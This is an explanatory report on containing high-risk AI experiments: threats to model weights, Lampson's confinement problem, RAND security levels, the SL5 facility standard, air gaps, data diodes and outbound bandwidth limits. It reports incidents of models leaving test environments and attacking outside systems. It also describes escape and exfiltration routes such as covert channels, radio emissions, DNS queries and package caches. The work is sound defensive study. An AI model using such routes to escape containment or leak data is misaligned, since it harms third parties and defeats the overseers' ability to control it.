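# Isolated computing for high-risk AI experiments: hardware, networks, contracts and logs

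## What isolation is meant to contain

Isolated computing, in AI research, means running a model on computers separated from other users and networks by physical, network, software or contractual barriers. Laboratories use it for high-risk experiments, which are training runs or tests in which the model, its outputs or its actions could cause serious harm if they got out. Other fields have long used similar precautions. Governments keep secrets on machines with no outside connection, and microbiologists handle dangerous organisms in sealed rooms. Unlike a secret document, an AI model can write and run programs, and it may look for a way past the barrier simply because its task seems to require one.

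Much of the concern is about the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of such data out of a protected system.

### Two high-risk experiments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to break into deliberately flawed software, the model needs a working computer to practise on, and successful training makes it better at breaking in. The experiment therefore produces weights worth stealing and gives an unfinished model the means to run code. In the arrangement OpenAI described in a 2026 technical report, each training or evaluation run had its own container, a walled-off software environment that typically included a command line,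 the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI controlled the container's network boundary separately, and some runs had more access than others.

The other case is a capability test with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI's example is ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can discover and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it without the classifiers that normally keep a released model from dangerous hacking, to find out the most the model can do. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further and tested models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the aim was to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have.

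The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) defines higher-risk testing in nearly the same way, as testing where the model can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, or where the testers have reduced or disabled its safeguards. The agency also warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. That advice is almost self-evident for a test with the safeguards off, because whatever contains the model must then be outside it.

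### Four dangers

**An outsider steals the weights.** RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief pays only the running cost and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted 38 ways to get at weights, from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and observed that attackers had used the vast majority of them against real targets. A leak of weights is also irreversible, because the company cannot recall a copied file. Unauthorised use of a model that has not been copied does less lasting damage, because the company can cancel the credentials used to reach it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of an online forum had been using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026, reportedly through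 the credentials of a contractor's employee.

**The model acts on outside systems.** A model can harm people who never agreed to the test, even if nobody steals or moves its weights. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models left a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model does not always have to break through a barrier to reach outside systems. In AISI's case, Scientific American pointed out that the agents did not escape from a sandbox, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) adds cases in which a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator left the connection open by mistake. Barriers that fail, are forgotten or are deliberately left out need different fixes.

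**An insider carries something out.** Locks and firewalls do little against an insider, who has a badge and a password. Weights are a large file, and a laboratory can monitor where copies go. The ideas behind a model's design and training, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers, are harder to contain because some can leave in a short conversation or after a glance at a screen. In RAND's earlier interviews, experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk but disagreed sharply about the remedy. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought a cut that large was unnecessary or unworkable.

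**One tenant's work reaches another's.** A tenant is a customer of a shared data centre or cloud. Tenants may share processors, storage or network equipment, with only software to keep them apart, and a flaw in that software can give one tenant access to another's work. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) lists isolation failure and leakage between tenants among the threats to test infrastructure. Another tenant's program may read data from the experiment, or the model under test may reach another tenant's work.

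Barriers against theft and barriers against a model's own actions partly overlap. For example, a laboratory that cuts every outside connection hinders both spies and the model. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable models from states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues treat a misaligned model as "a distinct form of insider threat". They judge that defences against it "substantially overlap" with defences against foreign states, but their first version contains no measures specific to it.

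A narrower barrier can prevent the theft of a model's weights without preventing the model from attacking other computers. Frontier models' weights run to terabytes, so a strict cap on the data leaving a building is a strong defence against their theft. But a command that damages someone else's server may be a few hundred characters long and would pass under almost any cap. Similarly, encrypting the stored weights protects them from a thief who copies the disk but does not restrain a model that is already running. Nobody needs to guard a particular copy of openly published weights, as RAND notes, but a laboratory that tests such a model's hacking skills with its safeguards removed still has to keep it away from other people's computers.

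### Four kinds of isolation

Physical isolation puts computers that nobody else uses in a separate, guarded space. It can keep strangers and their programs off the machines, but it cannot stop traffic on a cable that leaves the room or prevent a trusted employee from carrying data out. Thiergart and colleagues would go as far as building the space to the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

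Network isolation limits what the computers can connect to. The strictest form is an air gap, where a system has no network connection to the outside. A data diode is less strict: it is a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. A firewall is weaker still, since it leaves a connection in place and filters the traffic. Network isolation can block traffic whether a spy or a model sends it. However, it does not control what people carry in and out on portable drives, and every permitted connection may allow more than its designers intended.

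Software isolation confines a program within a shared machine, usually with a sandbox, which is a restricted environment such as a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). The sandbox limits what the program can read, change and contact. Singh and colleagues note that AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials. Such a trial may not confine anything. A sandbox can give every run its own boundary with little overhead, but it cannot enforce that boundary once the program finds a flaw in the sandbox's software. This is a particular problem when the program is a model being trained to find flaws.

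Confidential computing is a set of processor features that protect data from the machine's own owner or operator by keeping it encrypted and hidden while a program uses it. It usually comes with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and the software it is running. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for protecting model weights, though it was not then ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026, including that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design these features to resist physical attack.

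Contractual isolation is a promise, such as a data-centre operator's agreement to run no other customer's work on certain machines or to admit only named staff. A contract can assign duties and liability and give the customer a right to inspect, but it cannot block messages, and a breach may go unnoticed unless somebody checks.

### The confinement problem

All four kinds of isolation face a problem that Lampson (1973) described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The problem is how a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data can be sure that the program sends none of the data back to its owner. Blocking unauthorised access is not enough, because the customer has let the program in on purpose. The customer also may not notice a leak, because it generally leaves no sign, unlike a faulty calculation, which produces wrong answers.

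Lampson sorted the escape routes into three classes:

- *Storage channels* are places such as files, which the confined program can write to and somebody outside can read, at once or later.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, since a program could encode data in the amount it charges. Restricting the form of the bill cuts the leak to a few bits, or tens of bits, but not to zero.
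- *Covert channels* are effects that nobody intended to carry information. A program that works harder at some moments than at others changes the speed of the whole machine, and another program on the same machine can observe the change. The signal is slow and noisy, but suitable coding can get a message through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not nil.

Later writers widened the term "covert channel", which now usually means any path not meant for communication, including storage, that two parties deliberately use to pass information. A side channel leaks information through a physical effect of computing, such as timing, power use or radio emission, which an outsider can read while the program runs normally. Unlike a covert channel, it doesn't require a program or person inside that is trying to get information out.

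Lampson's first remedy was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. That would suffice, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. The workable rule was that a confined program may call another only if the other is trusted or also confined. The trusted core of the operating system then has to block every channel that could leak information, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For known channels, the customer can specify in advance what goes into them, including the size of the bill, and the operating system can enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary.

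Such enforcement can take a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding option, which is to limit the capacity of each channel. If a channel passes at most *C* bits per second, then no more than *C* × *T* bits can leave in *T* seconds. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights (eight trillion bits) would take about 250,000 years to leave, while a 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes. Capacity limits therefore protect large secrets far better than small ones. A useful experiment also cannot reduce capacity to zero, because the researchers want its results, and test scores and logs are legitimate channels, like the bill in Lampson's example.

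### RAND's five security levels

No barrier stops every attacker, so a security claim needs to specify which attackers it covers. The commonly used terms come from RAND's 2024 study, which defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
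|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, with managed encryption keys |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few, narrow interfaces to the weights; two independent security layers |
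| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

The definitions describe systems at the first four levels as "likely" to thwart their attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker,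 while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The scale has a more basic limitation for high-risk experiments, because RAND built it to address the theft of weights and left other harms aside. A high level therefore doesn't measure how well a laboratory can contain a model. It is also unclear where a model would rank among the human attackers the scale describes. From SL3 upward, RAND advises defenders to assume that an attacker may be an insider or may know of software flaws that the software's makers don't. A model that starts out on the laboratory's own machines and can discover such flaws has both advantages.

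Strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. RAND warns that investment against hacking does not make bribery or physical entry any harder, and Singh and colleagues propose that a safety claim based on a test should be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. "Isolated" is therefore too vague a description to assess. The evidence has to show which of the four dangers each barrier stops, and how capable an attacker or model it can stop.

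## Dedicated hardware and the buildings that house it

Dedicated hardware is equipment that only one customer uses. For a high-risk experiment, a laboratory can reserve a single processor, a whole building or something in between. Reserving a larger unit means the experiment shares its surroundings with fewer other customers, but some systems stay shared at every size unless the laboratory separates them too.

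### From one processor to a whole building

The smallest unit of dedicated hardware is an accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processor that does the arithmetic of training and running models. Operators sometimes divide one accelerator among several tenants to keep it busy. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that if the operator does not properly clear the chip's memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what is left. Reserving the whole chip keeps other tenants off it during the experiment, but the operator still has to clear the memory afterwards. Other tenants may also still use the server's main processor, memory and network card.

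If a model breaks out of its sandbox on a dedicated server, it lands on a machine that holds nobody else's work. However, the server's motherboard carries a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. The controller works independently of the server's operating system and can install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. A management network links the controllers of many servers, and reserving one server does not take its controller off that network.

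A customer with a whole rack also has sole use of the fast links between the accelerators inside it. Traffic to other racks may still cross shared switches, and neighbouring racks draw on the same power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson list malicious use of power and heat among the dangers of multi-tenant sites.

A dedicated hall keeps out other customers' staff. The customer can decide who enters the hall, but usually not who enters the building. The operator's guards, electricians and cooling engineers may serve every hall. Sharing locks can also be awkward. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group, reported that incompatible card readers force multi-tenant sites to install "reader farms".

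A dedicated building ends most of this sharing, since the customer can have its own generators, cooling plant and guards. The building still relies on the same equipment makers, repair firms and spare parts as other data centres. Its neighbours are now whoever occupies the adjoining land, which is one reason the Security Industry Association (2026) wants security staff to help choose a site before anyone buys or leases it.

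Renting a separate space does not guarantee separate storage or management. A customer can rent an entire hall and still keep its files on the operator's shared storage system, or let the operator manage its servers over a shared network. Specialists also have not settled how large a dedicated space needs to be. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the systems that hold the most valuable weights need their own rack, room or building, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression of different secure areas.

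### The building in the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues' standard (version 0.1, March 2026) is probably the most detailed public plan for a secure AI building. Its assumed attacker has 1,000 experts, a $1 billion budget, state infrastructure and access developed over decades. The standard is mainly intended for a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more for its own research than for sale to customers.

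As well as weights, the standard protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs from which a rival could copy the model's abilities. A laboratory that worries only about the theft of weights and encryption keys may need to follow fewer of its rules for buildings than one that also fears sabotage or a model acting on its own.

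Each site has two kinds of space. A Red Zone is a hardened area for every system with network access to protected information, including the places where staff log in. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. The two may be in the same building, and one laboratory may have Red Zones in several cities. So researchers who want to work on the protected network from a downtown office need a Red Zone there.

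Red Zones follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). A SCIF's walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping. The SL5 version forbids windows unless safety codes require them, and pipes and ducts must not leave gaps. All equipment connects by cable, and staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a mantrap, a small lobby between two interlocking doors.

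The rules also require a response to alarms within 15 minutes if staff lock secret material in approved containers whenever the room is empty, and within 5 minutes if the material stays out. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's facilities command, lists hard drives among the items that staff lock away in the first kind of room. Staff can't lock a running computer cluster in a container, so an AI hall would presumably have to meet the 5-minute limit.

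Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs a continuous escort, and the laboratory logs what they do. If a hall is occupied day and night, keeping two people there takes 336 staff hours a week. That requires at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness.

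The laboratory has to vet these people itself. It asks them to complete a disclosure form modelled on the government's, interviews them and their referees, and rescreens them every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting has inherent limits and leave open whether it can be good enough for SL5 without government help.

Inside the Red Zone, the computers that process the protected weights stand in racks shielded to contain the faint emissions of working electronics, from which a spy might extract information. The shielding must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Whether the racks need the full 100 decibels is another open question.

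Version 0.1 has no measures specific to misaligned models, but some of its rules would still hinder one. For example, Thiergart and colleagues note that an advanced model might vary its computer's radio emissions to send messages, and the shielded racks would weaken that signal. The mantraps and escorts would not hinder a model already running inside, because they only restrain people.

The standard also differs from government practice in who approves a site. A US agency's accrediting official must approve a SCIF, whereas an SL5 laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The Security Industry Association's 2025 findings on ordinary data centres give some reason for doubt. They include cameras meant to recognise faces but mounted 18 feet up, perimeter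 systems that did not work when the data centre opened, and missing components that owners discovered only after the warranty expired.

### Planning, cost and construction time

The SL5 task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the building and the right hardware already exist. Shielding has to be part of the building's design, and chipmakers have to design security features into an accelerator before manufacturing it. A laboratory that waits until its models need SL5 protection will therefore have the building and hardware years too late.

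Published prices exist for SCIFs, but apparently not for AI data halls built to the same rules. Thiergart and colleagues give neither a building cost nor a construction schedule. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Plante Moran, puts the cost of larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot, while smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the average between $350 and $1,000. A US Army Corps of Engineers model (USACE, 2012) counts security labour separately from construction, so a builder's quote may not include the full cost.

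At $350 to $1,000 per square foot, a hypothetical hall of 100,000 square feet would cost $35 million to $100 million. This estimate is rough, because a hall full of accelerators needs far more power and cooling than an office, and all of it has to pass through the shielded shell. It also excludes the shielded racks and the computers. Still, it is far less than the price of a large AI campus. Tolomia (2026) reports that the price of one ordinary commercial campus in Michigan rose from an estimated $7 billion to $16 billion.

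Delay may be the larger expense. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 per cent of its total value. At that rate, roughly $40 million a month, a one- to three-month delay for secure construction at such a site would cost about as much as the hypothetical hall.

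Delays of that length are quite possible. Soundproof doors and power filters can take up to a year to arrive, according to Bryan Construction's *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play*. Government builders also face paperwork. A Navy command must first get approval for the need for a SCIF, then appoint a site security manager and prepare a construction security plan and several checklists (NAVFAC, 2022). Even a finished SCIF can't be used until it is accredited, which involves design reviews and on-site inspections. A private laboratory that certifies itself could skip some of these steps, but it would lose the assurance they provide.

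The rules may change during a project. Area Development reported in 2025 that the US intelligence director's office was updating ICD 705 for the first time since 2010 and expected to add protections against radio leaks. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still used the 2010 directive and technical specifications dated 2020. Their task force has since been preparing an adaptation for AI. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) lists a talk by task force member Luis Cosio on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 for AI data centres.

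### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, concerns the computers inside the building. NIST released it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Its document history lists only the July draft, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications have become requirements in federal contracts.

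NIST already has security guidance for scientific supercomputers. Guo and Tomlinson divide these supercomputers and AI data centres into the same four zones and examine how far the two differ.

| Zone | What it does in an AI data centre | Difference from a scientific supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Trains and runs models on linked accelerators | More accelerators, more varied chips and a large body of AI software |
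| Data storage | Holds training data and models | More raw data, with frequent exchanges with outside systems |
| Access | Admits users, administrators and data | Also handles outside requests to AI models, so it is more exposed |
| Management | Configures, schedules and monitors the other zones | Similar work, but much more to monitor and log |

The layout therefore carries over well. The access zone fits least well, because a commercial AI service answers requests from many different users and applications. A laboratory can avoid much of this problem in a high-risk experiment, since a cluster used only for internal tests does not need a public gateway. In that respect, the cluster can resemble a traditional supercomputer more than a commercial AI data centre, though researchers still have to bring in data and take out results.

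The problems caused by scale are harder to avoid. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. The size and speed of these systems also make it difficult to spot suspicious activity in time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that most traffic in a training cluster passes between its own machines, so defences at the outer boundary do not inspect it, and the internal networks lack the inspection points of an ordinary office network.

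The draft groups its threats under 14 headings, from poisoned training data to chips that silently produce wrong results. Some arise from sharing hardware, such as one tenant's program breaking out of a virtual machine and reaching another's data. But insiders, tampered hardware, malicious software packages and altered firmware also threaten a customer that has its own building. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders too, much as Thiergart and colleagues do with misaligned models.

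Their six recommendations are general:

- Strengthen the access zone, and log requests to models along with the answers.
- Monitor how people and programs use data, models and the internal network.
- Check every user, device and program continuously, an approach known as zero trust, and use hardware that verifies its own software.
- Require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into service.
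- Design training runs to survive hardware faults.
- Build in security and verification from the start.

All six make sense for a high-risk experiment, but none is a design for containing it. Guo and Tomlinson also leave the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate NIST project. An operator who followed the whole draft would still need another source, such as the SL5 standard, to decide what kind of building should house the computers.

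### What dedicated hardware leaves in place

Isolation is meant to contain four dangers, and dedicated hardware deals best with leaks between tenants. The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis considers only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant, so it is a useful check on how far dedicated hardware helps with the other three. Even for these data centres, it finds serious gaps in existing standards for management controllers, firmware, suppliers and radio emissions.

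Management controllers are a particular concern because one break-in can spread through them across a whole cluster. The foundation advises operators to put the management network in their most protected category, isolate it and tightly restrict access to the controllers. A laboratory that owns all its servers can do this more easily than a tenant can, but it still has to take these steps.

Firmware runs beneath the operating system, and malicious changes to it can survive a reinstallation or a new disk. Guo and Tomlinson note that some firmware attacks become feasible when an attacker has full control of a server, which a customer may get by renting the bare machine. A dedicated server keeps other customers off the hardware during an experiment, but it can also give the experiment more control over that hardware than a virtual machine would. The next user may then inherit changes the experiment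 made to the firmware.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance on AI training and testing from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. It also advises developers to expect AI agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and security flaws. A virtual machine is easy to delete after one test, but a server full of accelerators is too expensive to throw away, so an operator who reuses one needs a reliable way to confirm that its firmware is unchanged. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a fixed component that checks software before it runs.

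The SL5 standard goes further and requires accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. This makes it much harder for an intruder or a model on the server to replace the firmware, but the laboratory then has to trust the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. Few companies make the key equipment, so the laboratory may not be able to switch to a manufacturer it trusts more. The foundation notes that the lack of suppliers also weakens buyers' bargaining power.

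Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where possible, running background checks on developers and physically inspecting critical parts. They also ask laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. This can reveal a fault that all the chips share, but it is unlikely to catch tampering with a single chip. If one accelerator in a delivery of 10,000 has been altered, a random sample of 100 has only a 1 per cent chance of including it. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components from vetted makers, but private companies can use it only if they work under a government contract.

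Attackers can also reach a laboratory through its software suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, that came through a malicious package it depended on. A laboratory that installs such a package on a dedicated machine lets the attacker's code bypass the building's physical security. The SL5 standard calls for holding all outside data in a separate staging area, where it is screened for poisoned data and other hostile content, though Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening methods cannot reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

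Frequent hardware failures make several of these problems worse. Each replacement part is another item that comes through the supply chain, and a failed disk may still hold data when it leaves the building. Technicians have to enter often, and under the SL5 rules those without the top clearance need an escort every time. Training runs also save checkpoints, copies of the model that let them resume after a fault. The foundation points out that these copies are portable, so a laboratory that saves more of them to protect its work also increases the number that could be stolen.

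Authorised staff remain a risk even if every hardware part is genuine. The two-person rule makes it harder for one employee to steal a disk, but two employees could still conspire. A dedicated building mainly reduces how many people have the opportunity, because it keeps out other tenants' employees and the staff of a shared site.

Dedicated hardware does least about a model's actions on outside systems, because those depend on its network connections and not on the building.

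## Separate networks and the connections that remain

To keep a model away from other people's computers, a laboratory has to control its network connections. It can rarely remove them all, because experiments need software and data from outside and researchers need the results. Designs for separate networks therefore include some way to move data in and out.

### Firewalls, blocked routes and air gaps

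*AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (2026), a guide by a Microsoft employee who writes as damocelj, compares three ways to connect a cluster (a group of computers working as one system) in Microsoft's cloud. In the most open, the machines fetch software from the public internet, and administrators control them through a public address. The second removes the public addresses, so nobody on the internet can open a connection to the cluster, and a firewall allows outgoing traffic only to approved destinations. The guide calls this "fail-open" because a mistake in the firewall's rules may let data out.

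The third blocks every route from the machines to the internet, so it does not depend on firewall rules. If someone overlooks a connection that the experiment needs, the result will probably be an error message rather than a leak. For example, many AI programs download a model's weights when they start, and that download fails in a blocked cluster.

The third cluster has several network connections, although the guide calls it "air-gapped", which means having no network connection at all. Users reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection over the internet. Its software comes from a storage service that fetches copies from public sources. An attacker who took over that service or a user's VPN account might reach the cluster.

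Across a true air gap, data moves only when somebody carries it. The location of the gap still matters, because an isolated network can extend beyond land the laboratory controls. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 network has no connection to outside networks, but it can join sites in different cities over encrypted lines. They require two encryption devices in series at each connection between sites, made by different suppliers so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. They leave open whether this is enough to protect a long-distance line against a state.

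### What an experiment still needs from outside

**Software packages.** AI programs depend on many packages written by outsiders. In the blocked cluster, a cache fetches packages from public sources and keeps copies for the cluster to use. The machines never contact the internet themselves, but a malicious package can still reach them through the cache. The cache is also connected to both the cluster and the internet, so a model may try to get out through it. A package service did become an exit in one of the 2026 incidents. With an air gap, staff carry packages in on portable drives, which may be infected, and security updates arrive later.

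Some software is hard to install without a connection. According to damocelj, setting up Nvidia accelerators in an isolated cluster is complex and time-consuming, but customers can have Microsoft install and maintain the drivers. This gives the cloud operator a regular way to change software on the isolated machines.

Training data and models are too large for the routes that carry ordinary messages. Guo and Tomlinson describe a data transfer node, a server that moves files at high speed between outside storage and the data centre's own. Because files can move in both directions, they consider monitoring and logging essential there. In damocelj's example, an intermediate machine called a jump box downloads a model's weights and copies them to a shared folder, where the isolated cluster reads them. If the cluster can also write to the folder, the folder becomes what Lampson called a storage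 channel, through which data could reach the jump box and then the internet. A laboratory can bring in saved web pages in a similar way, so that a model can do research without a live connection.

**Name lookups.** Programs usually refer to other computers by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates the names into numerical addresses. If a local DNS server can't resolve a name, it normally sends a query to outside servers. That query is an outgoing message, so lookups can leak information even where a firewall blocks all web traffic. The SL5 standard builds on US government controls that explicitly include DNS in the traffic an organisation should restrict. An isolated network can run its own DNS server that holds only internal names and forwards no queries.

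A VPN lets researchers work from home, but a thief with a researcher's laptop and password may also be able to log in. SL5 staff can log in only from inside a Red Zone, which removes this risk but requires them to commute. Administrators can also work through the separate management network, which keeps running even if the laboratory unplugs the experiment's network.

**Monitoring.** Security staff need to see what a model is doing while it runs, so records have to leave the isolated network continuously. An outward-facing data diode suits this because it lets records out and no attack can come back through it. But staff cannot send a stop command through the same diode, so they need another way to end the run, such as a colleague inside who can cut the power. The diode also does not check what it carries, and much of the record may be text the model wrote.

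**Results.** A test score may be only a few digits, but a transcript of a hacking test can contain a working attack, so somebody should read the transcript before it leaves the isolated network. This takes time if a run produces thousands of transcripts. A training run also produces new weights, which may be the most dangerous result.

### Weight enclaves and staging areas

Within the SL5 network, systems that work directly with protected weights to train, run or study a model sit behind a second boundary, in a weight enclave. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no direct network link to enclaves at other sites. Systems that don't need the weights stay in the broader SL5 network, as do less risky models.

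Only approved software may run inside an enclave. Staff must test each program and then sign it by attaching a cryptographic code that shows who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. They cannot write a new program and run it immediately. The accelerators check the signatures themselves, which makes it harder for an intruder who controls the server to run unapproved code on them. But a signature does not prove that a program is safe. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine several approved operations to leak data, and that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

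The broader network has looser rules because researchers need to try things out. Code that has not had a full human review may run there in confined machines with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind research in which a protected model writes and runs its own experiments.

If a laboratory followed these rules while training a model to hack, the model would run in the enclave and its practice targets would be in the broader network outside it. The model's commands would cross the enclave boundary as ordinary output. If the model broke out of a practice machine, it could threaten other systems in the SL5 network, but the outer air gap would protect the public by keeping it off the internet. The enclave would mainly protect the model's weights.

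The staging area that screens outside data is physically separate from the internal systems. Its automated tools have to check every kind of input a model might receive, including images, audio and configuration files, and they apply stricter thresholds to training data and infrastructure code. Anything suspicious goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The laboratory records which version of the screening tools checked each item so it can recheck it when the tools improve.

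### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes a stricter design for a narrower purpose. The plan is for SL5 facilities built specifically for inference (running a trained model to get answers). The design divides the system into partitions and uses one-way data diodes and formally verified transfer protocols.

A data diode can consist of a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, joined by an optical fibre. The receiving side has no light source, so changing its software cannot reverse the flow of data. A firewall relies on software and settings that an intruder may be able to alter. However, the receiver behind a diode cannot confirm that a message arrived or ask for it again. Most internet connections depend on such replies, so a system with a diode needs special transfer software.

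Some designs use only an inward path. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, describe a terminal that runs its own AI model and receives data by broadcast or through a diode, with no return path to any network. They have applied for a patent on parts of the design. Such a terminal suits a person who reads the answers at the terminal itself. A data centre with users elsewhere also needs an outward path for its answers, and a diode on that path does not limit what the answers contain.

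Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, for example that it accepts only messages in a certain format. The proof can rule out classes of software flaws that an attacker might use to get through the boundary between networks. It can't show that the specification is strict enough, or that a correctly formatted message contains no secret.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a slide presentation by a RAND researcher and a consultant (Comer and Young, 2026), starts from the losses to be prevented and then removes every step and feature that an AI data centre can do without. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, few people on site and a service that tolerates delays. The presentation concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

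RAND considers its design feasible today with proven technology but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make it impractical for most other users.

They also make it a poor fit for many high-risk experiments. RAND designed the facility to run trained models, not to train them. Training constantly changes the weights, and researchers often have to correct the code or add data during training. Testing the capabilities of a finished model is closer to the facility's intended use, but a hacking test requires the model to write and run new programs, which is hard to allow when the software is fixed.

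### Limiting how much data can leave

The SL5 design also limits the rate at which data can leave a weight enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that, whatever the method. The limit works even if the defender does not recognise the attack. Anthropic already limits outbound data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if other defences fail.

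As with Lampson's capacity limits, the time needed to steal a file depends on its size and the speed of the connection. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the thief uses the whole connection without interruption.

| Outbound limit | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
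| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |

At the lowest rate, the laboratory has about three months to notice the theft. If it never notices, nearly four terabytes could be copied out in a year, so the right limit depends on how long the weights will remain valuable. The limit must also apply to the combined traffic of all outgoing connections, because the file could be copied out in just over nine days over ten connections at one megabit per second each. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a specific limit.

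Limiting outbound bandwidth to protect model weights assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. This may be true only of the largest models. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is eight gigabytes and could be copied out in about 18 hours at one megabit per second. A small model trained for a dangerous task may therefore need other protection.

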